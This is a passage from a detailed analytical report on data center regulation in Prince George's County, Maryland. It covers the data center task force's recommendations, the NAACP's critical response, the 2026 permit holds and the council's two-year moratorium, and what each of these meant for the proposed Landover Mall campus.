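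The extension to June 30 angered some opponents, who called it a stalling tactic. Maryland's primary was on June 23, so the new deadline let officials delay a decision until after the vote. The campaign had been trying to make data centers an election issue. Hartwell had urged students to vote in the primary at a University of Maryland panel in February, and Frazier McCollum invited supporters to a forum for council candidates in April.

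The timing fits the opponents' suspicion but does not prove it. The council could still have voted on new rules before the primary while permits were on hold. If officials wanted to avoid a difficult vote, the council was at least as responsible for the delay as Braveboy.

The permit hold was due to end on June 30, but Braveboy extended it again on June 29 in Prince George's County's *Executive Order No. 15-2026* (2026), again citing the council's need for time. The council's agenda for that day included the two-year moratorium it adopted on July 7.

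## The task force report and the NAACP's reply

The county's Planning Department published the data center task force's report, which contained 14 recommendations for new rules, on November 24, 2025. In a reply published in March 2026, the NAACP and an environmental justice group argued that the task force had neglected pollution, health and race, and had not given residents a real say.

### The task force

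The council created the task force through resolution CR-016-2025, which council member Edward Burroughs proposed. The task force was to study the risks, community benefits and possible revenue of qualified data centers, and to suggest where and how the county should allow them. The resolution called for 15 members when it left committee in March 2025, according to Prince George's County Council's *Council Members Fisher and Watson Hold AKA Day at Council Meeting* (2025). It called for 20 by April 15, when the council adopted it unanimously, according to Prince George's County Council's *Council Adopts Resolutions on Data Centers, Utility Prices* (2025). The final report of the Prince George's County Data Center Task Force lists 19 members.

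Burroughs, by then the council chair, and the county attorney, Anthony Jones, led the task force. It also included council member Wala Blegay and one staff member each from the permitting department and the county's Economic Development Corporation. Five members came from builders, investors and business groups, three from water and electric utilities, and two from construction unions. The other four were an environmental scientist from the University of Maryland, a civic association representative, a state advocate for utility customers, and Staci Hartwell of the South County Environmental Justice Coalition, the only member from an environmental group. Business groups, unions and electric companies, which could all gain from data center construction, held nine of the 19 seats.

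The task force's co-chairs counted eight meetings between May and November 2025, although the Prince George's County Council lists seven on its website. Members toured data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, and Frederick County, Maryland. Early speakers at the meetings included a commercial real estate executive, an electrical contractor, a Frederick County official and the utilities.

According to the Prince George's County Qualified Data Center Task Force's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), Hartwell asked in September for a wider range of speakers, naming state regulators, the grid operator PJM and the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group. Jones replied that PJM had already agreed to come. The task force's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists a PJM executive and a Prince William planner for the next meeting.

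Mark Scarano of Pepco, the local electric company, told the September meeting that any project above 50 megawatts needs a feasibility study, which can cost up to $1 million, and may then wait five or six years for a connection. A campus that applied in late 2025 might therefore not get power until 2030 or 2031. Scarano would not discuss Landover itself, citing confidentiality.

Hartwell suggested at the same meeting that Landover's 820 megawatts might not include cooling, and that true demand could reach 1,300. That is probably too high, because cooling and other overhead would have to add almost 60 percent to the servers' own use, and in large new data centers they usually add 10 to 30 percent. Lerner had also described 820 megawatts as the most the campus could draw.

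### What residents said

The Planning Department hired Gensler, an architecture and planning firm, to run four public meetings. The three in July 2025 drew 37, 69 and 44 people, or 150 in all. The co-chairs wrote that more than 600 people attended the four meetings, which would put more than 450 at the last one, on October 25. Streetcar Suburbs had reported about 300 that day, which would still be most of the total attendance.

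Participants moved among tables on three subjects: concerns and how to reduce them, community benefits, and the design and location of buildings. They spent about 20 minutes on each and wrote their comments on sticky notes, while interns also took notes. Gensler's staff typed everything into a spreadsheet, added comments residents had emailed, and sorted it all by topic.

They counted 628 responses about concerns, 213 about benefits and 158 about sites and design. About a third of the concerns, 208, were environmental, including 82 about energy and emissions and 66 about water. Another 175 were about governance and planning, such as impact studies and trust in county leaders. Of the rest, 110 were about economic effects, 96 about zoning and 39 about noise.

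These numbers count comments, and one person could leave several. They are a fair guide to which subjects came up most, but not to how many residents opposed data centers. None of the three table subjects was whether the county should allow data centers at all, so a resident who wanted none would mostly have had to say so while answering another question. Gensler did create a category for building nothing, or building something else, and put five responses in it.

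Crystal Carpenter, the civic association representative, had asked the organizers to record participants' zip codes, race and gender so that the task force could tell whether they were representative of the county's population. Gensler's Elaine Asal said in September that, because of privacy concerns, the organizers had instead asked people to put stickers on a map to show where they lived.

The October meeting also seems to have come too late to change much. Asal presented six community priorities to the task force on September 10, and the final report contains the same six. The members were due to see a draft of the report on October 8, more than two weeks before the largest public meeting. The people who came in October may have repeated what others said in July, but the main findings were in place before most participants had spoken.

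### The 14 recommendations

The task force considered the existing zoning ordinance "relatively robust", so it did not set out to rewrite it. It borrowed most of its ideas from Loudoun and Fairfax Counties in Virginia, Frederick County, the Atlanta area, and New Albany, Ohio. It worded nearly all of them as things the county "could" do and left the council to choose.

The first three recommendations concern location. Recommendation 1 would continue to allow data centers by right in industrial zones, require a special exception in rural and agricultural zones, and prohibit data centers in neighborhood and town centers. Recommendation 2 would protect farmland preservation areas, the county's mapped network of natural land, and land within half a mile of a working transit station.

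Recommendation 3 would create an overlay zone to draw developers to brownfields (old industrial land that may be contaminated) and other underused sites, such as closed federal facilities. A data center inside the overlay could be taller, cover more of its lot or stand closer to the property line. In return, the developer would have to add noise controls and planted or built buffers.

Three more recommendations deal with the environment. Recommendation 4 would make developers submit a plan for managing energy, water, stormwater and trees, and name a person responsible for carrying it out. Recommendation 5 would allow faster review or looser design rules for projects that exceed environmental standards, although many residents had asked for closer scrutiny. Recommendation 6 asks the county to lobby for a state surcharge on data centers' energy use.

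Recommendations 7 to 10 cover design and noise. Number 9, the most concrete, would increase the minimum distance between data centers and homes from 300 feet to 400. A developer could still build at 300 feet by placing the main building between the homes and the noisy equipment and planting a year-round screen. The task force rejected 500 feet, the longest distance it had found elsewhere, because that would rule out most of the county's workable sites.

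The current 300-foot rule may not apply in every zone. The ordinance sentence that the task force quoted also requires at least 25 acres, and elsewhere the task force's report applies that minimum only to rural residential land. If the whole sentence applies only to that zone, a 400-foot rule for all zones would be a larger change than a 100-foot increase.

Recommendation 10 calls for decibel limits and permitted hours for testing backup generators, but the task force did not choose particular limits or hours. Operators have to run the generators regularly to make sure they will start in an outage, so neighbors hear them even when there is no outage. Fairfax County limits routine tests to two hours a day, between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. Frederick County allows them only on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m.

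Two recommendations would change the approval process. Recommendation 11 would require a special exception for every data center. Recommendation 12 would add a separate public hearing on the detailed site plan for planned developments, a kind of rezoning in which a developer gets more flexible standards in exchange for a coordinated plan. Its title refers to site plan review "for all data centers", but its text covers only planned developments.

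The last two recommendations concern community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises things such as local jobs, training or money for parks in return for support. The county already has one with the MGM National Harbor casino, signed in 2013, and a committee that checks whether MGM complies. Recommendation 13 would set up an advisory group and a similar committee for data centers. Recommendation 14 would write minimum requirements for local hiring, minority-owned contractors, training and infrastructure into county law, and leave further benefits to be negotiated for each project. Developers would report every year, and those that broke their promises could lose tax incentives or permits.

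The penalties matter because, as the task force warned, many such agreements are only statements of good faith. But recommendation 14 would attach the agreements to site plan approval, and most data centers in the county are exempt from that step. The recommendation would do little for by-right projects unless the council also ended the exemption, which none of the 14 recommendations clearly proposes.

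### Where the recommendations conflict

The council could not adopt all 14 recommendations as written because two of them conflict. Recommendation 1 would allow an industrial data center by right, while recommendation 11 would require a special exception for the same project. The two also differ on town centers, as the table shows.

| Type of land | Rule in November 2025 | Recommendation 1 | Recommendation 11 |
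|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | By right | By right | Special exception |
| General commercial | By right | Not mentioned | Special exception |
| Rural and agricultural | By right on large sites | Special exception | Special exception |
| Neighborhood and town centers | By right | Prohibited | Special exception |

Recommendation 8 proposes that the county allow larger buildings, closer spacing and less parking in planned developments to encourage developers to choose them "in lieu of" special exceptions.

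The conflict is partly deliberate, since the task force meant to give the council options, but it left readers with very different ideas of what the county had decided. Blegay told WTOP, in *Report offers 14 recommendations to guide data centers in Prince George's Co*, that the new process "will require some sort of special exception". FOX 5 DC's *Prince George's County releases long-awaited report on data centers in area* described the recommendations on oversight as some of the most aggressive yet. Both descriptions fit recommendation 11. If the council chose recommendation 1 instead, developers on industrial land would go through the same process as before.

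Fairfax County combines the two approaches. It allows data centers by right in several commercial and industrial zones, but only up to 40,000 or 80,000 square feet, and requires a special exception for anything larger. The task force described this system but did not recommend it, and none of its 14 proposals would set a floor-space or megawatt threshold above which a project needs closer review. The Landover campus, at 4.1 million square feet, would be about 50 times Fairfax's higher limit.

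### What the rules would have meant for Landover

Recommendation 11 would have made the clearest difference. Lerner would have had to justify the project at a public hearing, and the county could have refused it.

Recommendation 1 might have banned the campus or might not have touched it. Burroughs told the September meeting that the mall site was in the M-X-T zone, a mixed-use category from the old zoning ordinance. If the land is now in a town center zone, recommendation 1 would prohibit a data center there. If it is in the general commercial zone, recommendation 1 does not address it. (Burroughs's use of the old name hints that Lerner's approval came under the old ordinance, but officials often go on using old names, so it settles nothing.)

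The overlay in recommendation 3 could have helped Lerner, whose site is paved and had stood vacant for years. The Coalition for Smarter Growth supported the project for that reason. But the council would have to decide which sites qualified, and Blegay told WTOP that members favored large projects only "far away from the community".

A 400-foot setback could have shrunk the campus considerably. If the 87 acres formed a square with homes along every side, a 300-foot setback would leave about 42 acres for buildings, and a 400-foot setback about 30. The actual loss would be smaller, because the site is not square and the rule would apply only where the site directly borders homes or residential land, but five large buildings would still have been much harder to fit.

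The recommendations are for future rules and would not automatically have stopped a project that already had its approvals. None deals with data centers that were approved but not yet built. Loudoun and Fairfax Counties both protected earlier approvals when they tightened their laws. The residents who had done the most to draw attention to the issue got the least from the recommendations, although Jones had said in September that these would address the concerns of people living near sites like Landover Mall.

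### The judgment that benefits outweigh harms

In a letter at the front of the report, Burroughs and Jones wrote that the task force believed the economic and community benefits of data centers would outweigh the drawbacks, including higher electricity rates. They expected data centers to broaden the tax base and bring investment to neglected parts of the county.

The report offers little support for the co-chairs' firm conclusion. Its introduction describes research on environmental effects as "limited at best" and says people still disagree about whether the benefits are worth the costs. Its next steps include a neutral economic analysis of that question, which had not been done when the co-chairs announced their conclusion.

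The letter also overstates the task force's unity. Blegay told WTOP that members disagreed on some recommendations because some worried that strict rules would discourage developers. Hartwell later advised on the NAACP's critical report.

On the day the report came out, 30 community groups and leaders wrote to the council asking for far more analysis first. In *County Data Center Task Force Report and Critical Next Steps*, they asked whether firefighters could handle large battery systems and stored diesel, and who would deal with the buildings once they became obsolete. The task force made no recommendation on fire response, and it mentioned planning for the end of a building's life only as something that might earn a developer a reward.

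The Prince George's County Council held a briefing on the report on January 27, 2026, according to its notice, *Council to Hold Virtual Briefing on Data Center Task Force Final Report* (2026). The notice listed Jones and Darryl Barnes, who had sat on the task force as head of a business group. By then Barnes chaired the Planning Board, which would decide future subdivision plans for data centers.

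### The People's Report

The NAACP published its reply on March 12, 2026, with the Center for Engagement, Environmental Justice, and Health (CEEJH), directed by University of Maryland professor Sacoby Wilson. In its announcement, the NAACP (2026) called the work independent and asked the council to extend its data center pause, which was due to lapse within days.

The NAACP's *The People's Report* (2026) was independent of the county but not of the campaign against Landover. It credits Hartwell as a strategic adviser and thanks Taylor Frazier McCollum, who started the Landover petition. Researchers from several law schools and a public health law center also contributed. The ties to the campaign don't make the evidence wrong, but they are a reason to read the report as the opponents' case.

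The contributors reviewed published research, government data and civil rights law. They also surveyed more than 85 county residents and 101 people in Virginia. They did not measure air, water or noise themselves.

In the county survey, 75 percent said they did not want a new AI data center in their community, regardless of what its operator did. Eighty-six percent disagreed that officials had been transparent, and 76 percent disagreed that a data center would help the local economy in the long run. The report does not explain how the NAACP found the respondents. Because the group was so small and the contributors included campaigners, the survey is better evidence of what concerned residents thought than of opinion across the county.

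The Virginia survey adds less. Ninety percent of respondents disagreed or were neutral when asked whether the Prince George's task force had surveyed them, but the task force had never claimed to survey Virginians. Only 22 percent expected a data center to benefit their local economy over the long term, a more interesting result because Virginia was the county's main example of economic success.

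The NAACP wrote several times as if the task force had proposed a particular data center, which it had not. It was also a little unfair about consultation, since Burroughs added the October meeting in response to the crowd at the September one. But the NAACP's broader complaint, that the county asked people more about how to manage data centers than about whether they wanted them, is consistent with how Gensler ran the meetings.

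### Air pollution and generators

Diesel generators are the main local source of air pollution at most data centers. They release fine particles, which can worsen asthma and heart disease, and nitrogen oxides, which help form ground-level ozone. Most data centers run them only for tests and outages, although the NAACP wrote that generators "power" many data centers. How much the generators pollute depends on how many there are, how clean their engines are and how long they run.

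The NAACP did not estimate any of this for Landover. By a rough calculation, backing up all 820 megawatts with 3-megawatt generators would take about 270 of them, not counting spares. If each ran for one hour a month, that would be about 3,300 engine-hours a year, next to apartments and a children's hospital. Rules on testing hours and engine quality would therefore matter to the neighbors.

The existing air data are stronger than the forecasts. The American Lung Association gave the county an F for ozone in 2025. A federal map puts it among the three Maryland counties with the most diesel particles in the air, although the map is based on emissions data and estimates, not directly on local monitor readings. State figures also show that Maryland's air has improved a great deal. Days above the ozone limit fell from 60 in 2005 to 13 in 2024, and days with too much fine particle pollution fell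 from 20 to one.

The NAACP predicted that a new data center could undo this progress. That is possible in the blocks around a large site, but the evidence for a countywide effect is weak. Monitors in Loudoun County, which has far more data centers, recorded an annual average of 7.3 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, below the federal limit of 9. The NAACP also thought it highly likely that pollution from Loudoun's data centers regularly reaches Prince George's County. Maryland officials say that air pollution drifts in from northern Virginia, but the report does not separate data centers from cars, power plants and other sources there.

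Its most alarming measurements come from Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large AI data center in 2024. To generate its own power, the company had installed about 35 gas turbines without permits. University of Tennessee researchers found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 79 percent immediately around the data center and by 9 percent in the nearby neighborhood of Boxtown. Average levels rose by only 3 percent.

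Lerner does not appear to have proposed turbines, so Memphis is a poor guide to what a grid-powered campus would emit. It is still a useful warning about delays, because a developer facing a five- or six-year wait for Pepco would have a strong reason to consider generating power on site. The task force gave the county no recommendation on how to handle on-site generation.

### Water and noise

The NAACP said a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, the same figure as in the campaign's sign-on letter, and gave 300,000 gallons for a medium-sized one. Some of the water evaporates, and operators drain the rest to the sewers once salts and chemicals build up in it. Lerner has not said which cooling system it would use.

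Even 5 million gallons a day would be only about 3 percent of the roughly 160 million that WSSC Water, the local utility, typically supplies. Drought is a more serious concern, because a data center has to keep cooling its servers when WSSC's sources, the Potomac and Patuxent rivers, run low, whereas a golf course can stop watering. The NAACP asked the county to make developers disclose their expected water use, cooling system and wastewater chemicals before approval. That seems sensible, since nobody can judge the effect without those facts.

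The NAACP's concern about stormwater is less convincing for this site. The land drains to Lower Beaverdam Creek, part of the Anacostia River system, and includes protected wetlands. The NAACP warned that roofs and roads would increase runoff above pre-development levels, but much of the land was already paved for the mall. With the planned pond and underground storage, a campus might not send more dirty water into the creek than the old parking lots did.

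The report has very little evidence on noise. In the survey, 88 percent of respondents strongly agreed that they were worried about it. The local examples are a concrete plant in Bladensburg and an industrial site in Cheverly, where residents complained of early-morning and low-frequency noise. Neither is a data center, and the NAACP gave no sound measurements from one. The NAACP's proposal for separate limits on low frequencies is still reasonable, because a low hum carries a long way, passes easily through walls, and can be missed by ordinary decibel limits.

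### The people near the site

The NAACP's central argument concerns the people who already live with pollution. It wrote that Landover's residents are mostly Black or Hispanic and that 18 percent of them live below the poverty line. Several highways and a football stadium add traffic fumes. About 11 percent of the county's residents have no health insurance, compared with 6.3 percent statewide, so people who became ill from pollution might have more trouble getting care.

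Ratings of the area's burden vary by index. A Centers for Disease Control and Prevention index rates a Landover census tract at 0.86, where 1 is the worst. On CEEJH's own index, Landover scores 0.94 in the report's text but 73.54 in one of its tables. By contrast, Nature Forward found that Maryland's official tool does not label the mall site's tract overburdened. State law uses that label for a tract where at least three environmental or health indicators are worse than in 75 percent of tracts statewide.

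Part of the gap comes from the factors each index includes. The state's tool leaves out race, ethnicity and language, which the NAACP considers a flaw because discrimination has shaped where people live and how healthy they are. Including those factors may well identify the people most at risk, but it also means a high score does not directly measure dirty air, and the NAACP sometimes treated it as if it did.

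The argument has a solid basis in history. In 2016 residents of Brandywine, a mostly Black community in the south of the county, filed a civil rights complaint over a new gas-fired power plant. They already lived near two other power plants, gravel mines, a coal ash dump and a federal toxic cleanup site. State agencies later reached an agreement with federal officials to improve public participation.

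The task force wanted to put data centers on industrial land, away from homes. But the people who live closest to industrial land are often those who already breathe the most pollution. In 2024, county officials named land near a Brandywine power plant as a likely location for data centers. Zoning by land use alone could protect Landover while adding to the pollution in Brandywine.

### What the NAACP wanted instead

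To deal with that problem, the NAACP called for a review of cumulative impacts. A developer would have to add its expected pollution, noise, traffic and heat to what a neighborhood already experiences, and the county could refuse projects in places that already have too much. The NAACP modeled this review on the CHERISH Act, a bill that Maryland's legislature had not passed. It also wanted a community role in monitoring, public reports on water and energy use, and backup power that produces no emissions.

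The NAACP agreed with the task force on several important points, including the need to limit generator testing and to have an advisory group with community members. It also backed special exceptions for every data center, so it supported recommendation 11 more firmly than the task force did.

The task force and the NAACP disagreed most about distance. The NAACP proposed at least 1,000 meters between a data center and places such as schools, churches and senior homes, or 750 meters with dense planting, compared with the task force's 400 feet (about 122 meters). The NAACP based its figure on research showing that traffic and generator pollution can stay high for 500 to 1,000 meters. The Landover site is only about 600 meters across and has a children's hospital close by, so such a requirement would have ruled out the campus.

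Other parts of the plan are harder to use. Under the task force's heading about limiting data centers outside industrial zones, the NAACP recommended a public education program on climate change but never said which zones should allow data centers. It also set a countywide target of 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter. The county could hardly meet that target alone if, as the NAACP argued, much of the pollution blows in from Virginia.

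The NAACP wrote that the community "should have the final say" on whether anyone builds a data center. It did not say whether that meant a referendum, a vote by the proposed oversight board or something else.

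## The two-year moratorium of July 2026

Council chair Krystal Oriadha and council member Tom Dernoga sponsored the two-year moratorium, resolution CR-066-2026. It went before the council on June 29, 2026, the day County Executive Aisha Braveboy extended her hold on permits. The council changed the resolution's title, and apparently its substance, before adopting it on July 7. The adopted version seems to stop new subdivision plans but not permits, and permits were all Lerner still needed for the Landover campus.

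### The version introduced in June

The first version of the moratorium was broad. In its agenda for June 29, Prince George's County Council (2026) described a two-year stop on processing, reviewing and approving preliminary plans of subdivision that include a qualified data center. The resolution would also have paused building and grading permits for qualified data centers, so even a developer with nearly all its approvals would have had to wait. The council's summary listed no exemption for small data centers or projects already under way.

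The lack of a size limit mattered because a data center can be "qualified" with as little as $5 million of equipment, or less in some areas. At a typical recent construction cost of more than $10 million per megawatt, $5 million would pay for less than half a megawatt, enough to power perhaps 50 to 100 cabinets of ordinary servers. The June version would have treated a data center that small the same as an 820-megawatt campus.

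### The version adopted in July

By July 7, the resolution had a new title. Prince George's County Council (2026) listed it on that day's agenda as a moratorium on "the operation of hyperscale qualified data centers". The new title added the words "operation" and "hyperscale" and dropped the mention of subdivision plans and permits.

The word "operation" is strange, since the county had no hyperscale data centers. Taken literally, it would let a developer build one but not run it before July 2028. That restriction would not have affected Lerner, because the company had no permits or announced tenant, and Pepco had said that large projects might wait five or six years for a connection.

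The Banner reported that the moratorium prohibits the Planning Department from considering or approving data center applications. Nature Forward wrote that it blocks applications for preliminary plans of subdivision and detailed site plans but does not affect permits.

Nature Forward's page is probably right about permits. The group opposes the Landover campus and had no obvious reason to understate the moratorium's effect on it. The Banner also attributed the hold on Landover to Braveboy's order, which would be odd if the council had just stopped permits for two years itself. The page's dates are inconsistent, however. It puts the vote on July 17 in two places and on July 7 in another, and it gives both September 20 and September 30 as the end of Braveboy's permit hold.

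Council members do not appear to have explained publicly why they dropped the permits. They may have thought Braveboy's order was enough, although it lasted only until September 30.

The moratorium probably covers only hyperscale data centers rather than every qualified data center. The council's new title refers to hyperscale data centers, as does WTOP's *Prince George's Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026). The Banner and Inside Climate News wrote about data centers in general, but the council's own title is better evidence. However, the title gives no threshold, and the county's zoning law has no separate category for hyperscale data centers. Montgomery County's council avoided this problem by writing a 25-megawatt threshold into its pause. In Prince George's County, a developer and a neighbor could reasonably disagree about whether the moratorium applies to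 a 20-megawatt proposal.

### When it starts and ends

News reports gave no separate effective date, so the moratorium presumably began when the council adopted it on July 7, 2026, and will run until July 7, 2028. It can end sooner if the council passes legislation to regulate data centers.

Braveboy's permit hold was still in force at the July vote. It was due to expire on June 30, and she extended it on June 29 in Prince George's County's *In Support of Recommendations Forthcoming from the Qualified Data Centers Task Force* (2026). The council's own pause on subdivision plans had run out in mid-March, so the July vote started a new one, although the council wrote in June that the resolution "extends" a pause on both permits and subdivision plans.

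### How it applies to three projects

The change between June and July matters most for partly approved projects. The table shows how the June and July versions and Braveboy's order apply to a new proposal, to Landover, and to a small data center that is already running. It uses Nature Forward's account of what the council adopted.

| Project | June version | Adopted version | Braveboy's order, to September 30, 2026 |
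|---|---|---|---|
| New hyperscale proposal | Subdivision plan stopped | Subdivision plan stopped | No effect yet, because permits come last |
| Landover campus | Permits stopped for two years | Not stopped | Permits stopped |
| Existing small data center, no construction | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Existing small data center that wants to expand | Permits stopped if it is "qualified" | Probably not stopped | Permits stopped if it is "qualified" |

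The moratorium may delay a new hyperscale project by less than two years, because it covers county approvals and does not stop a developer from asking Pepco for power. A developer who asked in July 2026 might get a connection in 2031 or 2032. Lerner took about 14 months from its first filing to its final plat. If another developer filed in July 2028 and moved at the same pace, it would have its plat by about September 2029, roughly two or three years before the power arrived. It would still have to spend up to $1 million on Pepco's study without knowing what the county's new rules would allow, and many companies would rather spend that money elsewhere.

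The Landover Mall campus already had its subdivision plan and needed no detailed site plan, so the adopted moratorium did not apply to it. From July 7, only Braveboy's temporary order kept Lerner from getting its permits. The council did not address the campus itself until October.

Stopping detailed site plans also adds little to the moratorium's effect. Most qualified data centers in the county never need one. The few that do, such as those on agricultural land, would usually have to complete the subdivision stage first, which the moratorium already blocks.

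A small data center that is already open can keep running under either version. Adding a wing on its own lot would normally require a building permit but no new subdivision plan. Once Braveboy's order ended, the council's moratorium would probably not prevent the work, even if "hyperscale" turned out to cover small data centers.

### The vote

The council could adopt a pause because Maryland gives its counties home rule, meaning broad power over their own affairs, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*. In Virginia, Loudoun County's attorney told the county's supervisors in July that state law forbids moratoriums except in narrow circumstances.

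Carpenter, Hall and colleagues reported for AFRO American Newspapers that Tim Adams cast the only vote against the moratorium and three members abstained. Adams objected that two years was too long. The council has eleven seats, so at most seven members voted in favor. Neither AFRO nor The Banner named the members who abstained or gave their reasons.

Oriadha told Inside Climate News that the council had united behind the view that "no additional project should be moving forward at this time". That was generous, since four members did not support the resolution. Still, the one member who voted no objected to the length of the pause and did not, in the published accounts, argue that the county should resume approving data centers immediately.

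The meeting was more evenly divided than the October 2025 gathering in Landover, where only one speaker supported data centers. This time a group of supporters came in neon caps and T-shirts that read "Face the Future". They testified that data centers use less water than opponents claim and that the economic benefits outweigh the harms. Greg Smith, a board member of Sustainable Hyattsville, said he was not being paid to speak and that it would be nice to know whether others were. Oriadha said "big industry" could pay people to come and speak every day.

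The Banner reported no proof that the group was paid. Payment would make the group weaker evidence of public opinion, but it wouldn't make the claim about water false. Even the campaign's highest estimate of a hyperscale data center's water use is a small share of the local supply, so the supporters had a fair point, at least outside a drought.

### The case for a ban

Oriadha supported a full ban, saying at the meeting that residents had "spoken loud and clear" against having a data center in the county. Her colleagues disagreed about a ban, and she accepted the two-year moratorium as a compromise that would keep projects from advancing while they talked.

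For opponents of data centers, a ban has one clear advantage over a moratorium: it doesn't expire. If the council passes nothing by July 2028, developers can again file for data centers by right in many parts of the county, and opponents would need to organize again. The Party for Socialism and Liberation and its allies were already campaigning for a complete ban, "not another moratorium", according to Nature Forward.

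A ban would also address objections that new rules moving data centers away from apartments would not. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who started the Landover petition, told the council that more data centers would worsen air quality and that putting them in rural and agricultural zones would do even more harm to the county's ecosystem.

The argument from public opinion is weaker than Oriadha made it sound. The Landover petition was open to people from outside the county. At a council meeting on September 1, one opponent said that "every survey" showed 80 percent of residents against data centers. The NAACP's survey found 75 percent, but its small group of respondents may not represent the county. Opposition is clearly strong and well organized, but its exact size is unknown.

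A county ban would do little about electricity bills either, as Oriadha acknowledged. She said residents were paying higher rates because of hyperscale data centers in neighboring places on the same regional grid, and that the issue needed national regulation. If Prince George's County banned data centers while Virginia kept building them, residents would avoid the noise and exhaust of a nearby data center but would still share a grid with Virginia's.

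Other members resisted a ban mainly for financial reasons. Sydney Harrison said he supported diversifying the tax base and pointed to the revenue that data centers bring to neighboring jurisdictions. He favored more research before the county allowed large projects, so a pause suited him better than a ban. Wanika Fisher, who represents the county's second district, later said the county's budget problems made data centers "worth the hard discussion". Braveboy and the former council chair, Edward Burroughs, had also pointed to the economic benefits.

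### The objection to two years

Alexander Austin, president of the Prince George's County Chamber of Commerce, agreed that the county should plan carefully but asked the council for a pause shorter than two years. "You have spent an enormous amount of time studying the issue," he said. Others who wanted a shorter pause warned that a long one could discourage investment.

The record partly supports Austin. The council had been using pauses to make time for new rules since September 2025. If the moratorium runs its full length, the pauses will span almost three years, with a gap in the spring of 2026. The council had also received the task force's 14 recommendations in November. Montgomery and Frederick Counties had each recently chosen a six-month pause, and Washington County, in western Maryland, had chosen a one-year pause.

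Wala Blegay, who had served on the task force, drew the opposite conclusion from its work. "What I found from it was unanswered questions," she said, giving the effect on water as an example. She was right that important questions remained, since nobody had yet done the neutral economic analysis the task force had called for. But some of her questions do not need two more years of study. The council could require developers to disclose their expected water use, as the NAACP had proposed.

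Harrison's reason fits a two-year pause even less well. He said that nobody had fully examined or understood the long-term effects of data centers, particularly over the next two decades. The county will not know in 2028 how a data center affects its neighbors over 20 years. It could learn more by studying the older data centers in Loudoun County, and could start right away.

The timing of the state's work on data centers is a better argument for waiting. Maryland had commissioned a study of how data centers affect air, water, the Chesapeake Bay and the power grid, due on September 1, 2026. State Senator Katie Fry Hester, who led the legislature's work on data centers, said counties needed time to update their zoning. She also pointed to a new state registry of data centers' energy and water use. It should help expose what she called "phantom load", which appears when developers file requests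 for the same project in several places and make future demand look larger than it is. The registry takes effect in January 2027, about when a six-month pause would have ended. A one-year pause would have given the council time to use both the study and the first months of the registry.

David Lapp, who represents Maryland's residential utility customers as People's Counsel, made the strongest case for a longer delay. "Anytime data center development is moved back," he told Inside Climate News, regulators get more time to close gaps that leave households paying for it. State regulators were still writing rules on the cost of local power lines, and federal regulators had ordered grid operators to propose reforms for other costs. Lapp said competition in AI did not justify hurrying, because somebody would still have to pay, and ordinary households should not.

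Unlike Blegay and Harrison, Lapp was waiting for specific rules that other bodies were already writing and could well need more than a year to finish. But his argument depends on the moratorium delaying demand for power. The wait at Pepco is so long that, even without a moratorium, a large data center proposed in 2026 would probably not have started drawing electricity before the rules were ready. The delay could still help, because utilities plan and build for large customers years before those customers open, and households can end up sharing the cost. It would help more if the moratorium also stopped developers from requesting power, which it doesn't appear to do.

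Disagreement among council members over what to do with the task force's report probably explains the two-year length better than any of these timetables. The Banner later wrote that the council had adopted the moratorium to give itself time to reach a consensus, with some members wanting a ban and others wanting regulation. A shorter pause would have been preferable in one respect, because it would have put more pressure on them to decide.

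### The promised legislation

The council said it would use the time to consider the task force's recommendations fully, along with "comprehensive legislation" on the zoning, siting and construction of new data centers. Its September 2025 resolution had also paused approvals while members worked on standards for the same subjects, Conduit Street reported at the time. That resolution expired before any such standards were in place.

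The council had already introduced two parts of a new law in March 2026. One bill would end the exemption from detailed site plans, and the other would require developers to meet with neighbors before applying for permits. On July 7, Shayla Adams-Stafford, whose district includes Landover, told her colleagues that she was drafting a bill, based on the task force's recommendations, that would address environmental and energy concerns.

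Fisher acted first, drafting a zoning amendment that tested how easily the moratorium could end. It covered only agricultural and residential zones, and Landover was in neither. In those zones, it would have allowed data centers only on certain properties, such as those with high-voltage power lines, landfills or officially designated brownfields. It would also have set minimum project sizes, increased the required distance from homes and places of worship, and required community benefits agreements. But it would have exempted data centers on more than 200 acres from detailed site plans, so some of the largest projects would have avoided the review that gives neighbors the most say. This exemption would have weakened the current rules for agricultural land, where data centers need a site plan.

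Fisher argued that her amendment was compatible with the moratorium. She wrote to The Banner that the pause applies only while the county lacks rules for data centers, and that her bill would provide those rules. The Planning Department's staff disagreed. Heather Urwiller, a program coordinator there, told the Planning Board in July that the amendment was "not a comprehensive piece of legislation" and ran counter to the resolution the council had just passed. She also noted that it did not define a brownfield and set no specific requirements for the benefits agreements.

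The wording of the moratorium supports Urwiller's position. Nature Forward quotes it as ending when the council passes more comprehensive legislation on "the placement, construction, and operation of data center uses". Fisher's amendment covered placement in two kinds of zone and left data centers in industrial and commercial areas under the old rules. Residents who opposed the amendment at the Planning Board used almost the same words as the moratorium, saying the amendment did not adequately address placement, construction and operation. One of them, Henry Wixon of Glenn Dale, wanted a law that also covered electricity, water, air pollution and environmental justice.

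Dozens of residents asked the Planning Board to oppose the amendment, and only one person, a political director for an electrical workers' union, spoke for it. The Board, whose advice would not have bound the council, unanimously accepted the staff's analysis but took no position. By September 1 Fisher had introduced her proposal as legislation, according to *Prince George's County debates data center regulations amid moratorium, public opposition* (2026), a 7News report republished by the radio station WCBM. Oriadha said she did not support lifting the moratorium.

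The provision for ending the moratorium early gives supporters of a ban a reason to resist any comprehensive law short of a ban. New hyperscale projects stay on hold while the council fails to agree, but if it passes a compromise, developers can apply under the new rules, even if those rules are strict. Members who want data centers have reason to pass a law as soon as possible.

Term limits required Fisher to leave office in December 2026, when about 19 months of the moratorium would remain. Most of the time set aside for writing the new law therefore falls under the next council.

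## The October 2026 law on the Landover campus

County Executive Aisha Braveboy's hold on permits was due to end on September 30, 2026. After that, county law probably would not have stopped Lerner from applying for permits to build the Landover campus. In October the council passed a law that requires the campus to go through a review the 2021 data center law had waived.

### Why the moratorium was not enough

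A moratorium pauses only decisions the county has yet to make, so the Planning Board's 2024 approvals of Lerner's subdivision plan and final plat stayed in place.

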